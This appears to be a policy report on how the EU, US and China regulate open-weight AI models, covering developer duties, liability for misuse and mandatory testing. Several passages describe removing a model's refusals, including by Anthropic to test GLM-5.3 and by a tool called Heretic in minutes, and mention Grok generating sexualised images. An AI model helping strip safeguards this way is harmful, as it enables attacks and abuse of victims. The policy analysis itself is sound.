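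## What the law requires, and who answers for misuse after release

A regulator can order a company that runs a hosted model to improve its filters, hand over its records or shut the model down. Once people have copied a model's weights, such orders have little effect. A law on open release therefore has to bind developers before they publish, the people who alter and distribute the model afterwards, or the people who misuse it. As of December 2026, the European Union has some rules of all three kinds. American law mostly makes large developers disclose how they manage risk, and China regulates services offered to its own public more than the weights its companies give away. None of these jurisdictions has a general ban on publishing powerful models.

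### What the EU asks of open developers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is the company that develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name. Letting Europeans download the weights counts as putting the model on the market, so a Chinese developer that does this has duties too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with about a billion weights typically takes that much, so the rule covers many models that run on a laptop.

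The law's text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives providers four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation and information duties, provided they publish the weights and their licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Z.ai's licence for the full GLM-5.3 probably fails this test, because very large companies must pass a security review before using the model commercially. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence, which should pass.

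The Act's basic duties have little to do with misuse, which it addresses through a stricter category for models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. A developer has two weeks to report that its model has passed this threshold, or will, and may argue that the model isn't dangerous. According to a recital of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the exemption for open-source models concerns transparency and doesn't extend to models that present a systemic risk.

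| Type of model | Documentation and information | Copyright policy and training summary | Risk tests, incident reports and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, not open-source | Required | Required | Not required |
| General-purpose, open-source | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Systemic risk, open or not | Required | Required | Required |

Several of the systemic-risk duties fit open release poorly. A developer must report serious incidents, but it has no records of what people do with private copies. It must also protect the model against theft, which is pointless once anyone can download the model. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, recognises how hard monitoring is after an open release and stresses safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

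The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model that would remove only the official upload and leave every other copy working. The Commission can therefore effectively control an open release only beforehand, by demanding tests and better safeguards. But the Act sets no level of ability above which a developer must keep the weights private, so the developer initially decides whether its own precautions are enough.

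### The modifier who slips under the threshold

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, which seldom happens. The modifier then has to document only the changes and the new training data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the one-third rule as indicative, so the Commission could depart from it in an unusual case. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that if nobody outside the original developer knows how much computing the model took, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

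Removing a model's refusals can take less computation than either threshold. Anthropic's removal of the refusals from GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of chip time. At a generous estimate of 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second for each chip, the total was about 1.6 × 10²² calculations. That is about 1/200 of the threshold for a systemic-risk model and about half of the lower threshold.

The rule spares the thousands of businesses that fine-tune a model on their own documents, as the Commission intended. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification adds to the danger. Removing the refusals probably matters more for misuse than any other change people make to open-weight models, and it takes less computing power than most. The Act's rules for general-purpose models therefore apply to the company that added the safeguard but almost never to the person who removes it.

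### American policy since 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied open weights at President Biden's request. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against agreed benchmarks and be ready to act.

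Biden's 2023 order, which had commissioned the study, also set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but Özcan and colleagues note that President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open models and left the decision to publish with the developer. It also told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate advanced models, including Chinese ones, for risks to national security. The weakness of monitoring became plain in September 2026, when CAISI reported how good GLM-5.3 was at hacking after the model had already been available to anyone for weeks.

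By then the argument in Washington was mostly about China. PPC Land (2026) summarises an Axios report on measures that officials had considered and dropped, for fear of stifling innovation:

- putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence
- an official advisory about threats from Chinese AI companies
- an executive order under which American firms could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
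- rules based on the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains.

In July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised another possibility, sanctions on Chinese developers who had stolen intellectual property. He said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). One of Axios's sources expected a slower approach than a ban, using procurement rules, the threat of listing and public pressure.

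Most of these measures would protect American customers or developers but do little about criminals who run the models privately. The proposal to make hosts liable comes closest to restoring some control. But Axios described the liability as being for security breaches, and it is unclear whether it would have covered a customer's crimes.

On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order reviving the pre-release safety review that he had abolished 17 months earlier. Nine days later the government used export controls, rather than the order, to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5. Almost eight weeks after the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the administration's movement towards safety review but was still asking for mandatory tests, so the order presumably did not require them.

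Some members of Congress want to go further. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to go through a Department of Energy testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. In April 2026 House members watched researchers demonstrate altered models, and one Republican, Andy Ogles, called it frightening how readily available they were, WXXI News reported.

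The binding rules have come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has revenue above $500 million a year must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model at release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Under either law, a developer can publish the weights of a dangerous model as long as it follows its own plan and makes the disclosures.

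### China

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus mostly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on the particular dangers of advanced models. Whoever runs a service that could influence public opinion must have it assessed for security and register the algorithm. These duties don't prevent a company from putting its weights on an American website for foreigners to download. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 seems to have been its own choice.

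Chinese officials see a danger in open weights. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warned that flaws in open models spread to the products built on them, and that criminals can use such models to make harmful ones. The framework is guidance, however, and is not binding. If the Commerce Ministry adopted the export controls it proposed in October 2026 and was strict about granting licences, China would have more direct power over open release than the EU or the United States has now.

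### Liability for one invented crime

Suppose a company publishes a capable language model trained to refuse harmful requests. A hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the result to a model-sharing site. A stranger downloads it, uses it to write an attack program, locks a private clinic's computers and demands a ransom. The clinic loses €300,000, and a patient suffers a lasting injury because her operation comes too late.

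The stranger has committed computer intrusion and extortion, and both victims can sue him. None of this requires a law on AI, but the police have to find him, and he probably can't pay damages.

The hobbyist who releases a general model without refusals has probably committed no crime. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which most European countries and the United States have joined, requires states to punish people who distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for breaking into computers, intending it to be used that way. A general model has too many other uses to fit that description easily, even without refusals. The maker of the GLM-5.3 version that Hugging Face took down in October ran a bigger risk by advertising it for offensive cyber work. A developer whose software removes refusals is a further step away from the crime. One such tool, Heretic, needs two lines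 of instructions and can finish in a few minutes, according to WXXI News. Its developer compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use.

The site has strong protection until somebody complains. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for what its users store unless it knows the item is illegal and fails to act quickly. So the clinic would have to show that the altered model was illegal in itself, which is doubtful. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields sites from most civil claims over information that other people provide. The law is unsettled on whether a file of weights counts as such information.

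The developer's liability is the hardest to decide. To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to prove that the developer acted without reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Two other people acted deliberately between the release and the injury, and courts often hold that a stranger's crime relieves the earlier party of responsibility. They are less willing to do so when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. Developers know that altered copies appear within days of a major release, so this developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the removal of its model's refusals.

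Marginal risk also matters for causation. If the stranger could have done the same with another open model, the developer will argue that its release made no difference to the clinic. A court would need evidence about what this attacker would have used instead, which is even harder to get than evidence about attackers in general.

Product liability could help the patient, since she wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only people, so the clinic gets nothing. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is uncertain whether this exemption covers a company that gives away its weights to attract customers for a paid service. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control takes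 over the maker's liability, but the hobbyist is probably exempt because he has no business. The patient could be left with a claim against only the stranger.

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question for AI systems by treating them as products under federal law. California's legislature took a different approach in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm done with copies that others had altered at low cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

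If a company had hosted the model, the legal difference would have been smaller than the phrase "accountable companies" suggests. The clinic's lawyers might have obtained records identifying the stranger, which is a real advantage. But the company could still have argued that he alone was responsible for the crime.

Making developers pay for every crime committed with their models would in effect ban releases by any developer that couldn't buy insurance. Exempting them from liability leaves the cost with people like the patient and gives a careless developer no reason to change. It seems better to hold a developer liable only if it published without testing an altered version of its model, or published after a test had shown that an altered version could do serious harm. The patient would still get nothing from a careful developer, but developers would have a reason to run the most important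 test.

### The EU's ban on nudification

Lawmakers can also prohibit a particular use. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids a company to offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also forbids offering a system that lacks adequate safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". This second rule covers general image generators and is the important one for open release.

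A developer is in a weak position if its model makes these images as soon as the user switches off a filter in the settings, since changing a setting is hardly a significant technical modification. A developer that left sexual images out of the training data has a better defence, because the user would have to train the model further. Ready-made variants are harder to classify, because making one takes some technical work but adding someone else's file to a generator takes very little. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may settle this.

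A developer that publishes its model's weights has a lighter legal duty to correct misuse after release than one that keeps them private. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a provider that learns of people getting round its safeguards must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, "such as open-source releases". It would be unreasonable to require developers to repair copies they don't control, but the lighter duty makes the safeguards they build in before release more important.

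It is also unclear whether the ban covers bare weights, since it applies to AI systems, and weights do nothing without software to run them. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for the Swedish digital rights group Femte juli, first says that sharing weights isn't obviously covered, but then says without qualification that uploading a variant made for undressing people is illegal. The first claim is safer until a court or the Commission decides, although the legislators surely had variants with no other purpose in mind.

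The ban mostly doesn't cover people who use a generator at home. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, points to a clause that excludes people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, and concludes that their conduct is largely a matter for national criminal law. Alexandersson thinks that making a fake nude on a private computer directly violates the ban, but the law firm's reading fits the wording better. In Sweden the relevant offences include unlawful breach of privacy, defamation and child pornography. Police generally learn of such a crime only when somebody shares the pictures, a victim complains, or they find the files while investigating something else.

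The ban is limited even for hosted services. It would have covered the images of fully undressed people that Grok made in January 2026, because they were foreseeable and the safeguards were poor. But the recitals exclude partial nudity that shows no intimate parts or sexual activity. Many of the roughly 3 million sexualised images Grok made showed people in bikinis or underwear, so much of what it produced in that period would apparently still be lawful under these rules.

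Small companies face the lower of the two maximum fines, so an app maker with a turnover of €1 million risks €70,000 at most. An anonymous one outside Europe may never pay anything. Intermediaries such as app stores are easier to reach, and the Commission began questioning them on the day the ban took effect. Anyone can also complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. These measures will probably make nudify apps harder for schoolchildren to find, which is an important benefit.

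The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises legislators for rushing the bans through the wrong procedure and notes that European companies can still export systems the EU prohibits at home. Alexandersson expects developers to block too much for fear of the fines, because a generator can't tell whether the person in a picture has consented. These criticisms are reasonable, but Alexandersson's applies mainly to hosted services, where a wrongly refused user can't get round the filter.

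### Testing every sufficiently capable model

Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models to undergo mandatory tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last being the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He argues that the tests, not prior assumptions, should determine whether open models are more dangerous.

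CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are suitable testers, and the EU's AI Office can demand evaluations. But delaying a release can affect a company's fortunes, and governments may misuse the power to do so. PPC Land points out that Anthropic was asking for mandatory tests while in litigation with the administration that would run them. The testers would need published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a way for developers to appeal.

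Somebody also has to decide which models are "sufficiently capable" before anyone has tested them. Computing power is easy to measure, but it can be a poor guide to capability. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into the much more dangerous GLM-5.3 by further training alone, and a small model can learn a lot from a large one's output. Running a quick, cheap screening test on every model above a low computing threshold, then fully testing those that score high, would miss fewer dangerous models than using a high threshold.

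Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails. If the model is hosted, its developer can improve the filters and test it again. An open model's developer has to choose between retraining it without the dangerous material, waiting until defenders are ready, and keeping the weights private. The same weights could pass as a hosted service and fail as a download, because testers would judge the service with its filters on and the download with its refusals removed. A law can therefore require tests of both open and closed models, but it can't use the same pass mark.

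Approval of an open model is also permanent, whereas a regulator can test a hosted model again two years later and order changes. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at Cambridge, told Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it run code and act by itself. That software keeps improving, so the test for an open model needs a safety margin for tools that nobody has built yet.

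The proposal's biggest weakness is that a country may choose not to join. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall quotes, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. An American law on testing would not have delayed GLM-5.3, though a Chinese one could have.

The effect of a partial agreement depends on how far behind those outside it are. A delay of a few months may be worth the effort when the risk is hacking, but it does much less against a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

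Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. Open weights would help countries check compliance with such an agreement, because any country can download a published model and repeat the tests. If a government had approved a dangerous model, the others would find out, but only after anyone could download it.
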